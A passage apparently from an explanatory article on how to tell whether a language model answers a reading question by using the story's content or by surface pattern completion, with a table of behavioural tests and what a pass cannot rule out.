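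Measurements without any intervention are much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues recorded how many of a model's internal values were close to zero as it read questions from 24 benchmarks. The ranking of the benchmarks by this count changed considerably when they added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, so the measurement depended partly on how the text ended. They therefore describe their findings as associations, not causes.

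Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal values, which outside researchers don't have for most frontier models. For those models, they have to rely on behavioural tests.

### Predictions and remaining loopholes

The predictions below are for the question about Wednesday unless the table gives another question. Training on similar puzzles could help a model pass any of the behavioural tests.

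| Test | Surface pattern completion predicts | Use of content predicts | What a pass cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | Ines | Ines | Almost any shortcut, including the last name in the text |
| Reworded story | More mistakes if the rule depends on the words; Ines if it depends on position | Ines | A rule based on position, or a list of synonyms |
| Tomas refuses | Ines | Tomas | A special rule for words of refusal |
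| Letter to Marta added | Marta, if the model names the last person | Ines | A rule that looks for verbs of giving |
| All four versions, scored as a set | Few complete sets | Most sets complete | A more elaborate shortcut that fits all four |
| Passage removed | A preference for one name, if the answer never came from the story | No reliable answer | Shortcuts that use the passage |
| Invented rule about the key | Ines | Tomas | A habit of naming the giver whenever a story has an unusual rule |
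| Supporting lines requested | Lines that share words with the question | The handover on Tuesday and the sentence about the cellar | Lines chosen after the answer, and reasoning that doesn't reflect the actual computation |
| Question about the attic | Ines | The story doesn't say | A habit of declining whenever a word in the question is missing from the text |
| Delayed question | More mistakes as the story gets further away | Ines, unless length itself does harm | Word matching over a long distance |
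| Changed fact patched in | Only answers that name the key's holder change | Every dependent answer changes and the others don't | A patch that works like an edit to the text, or a mechanism limited to stories of this kind |
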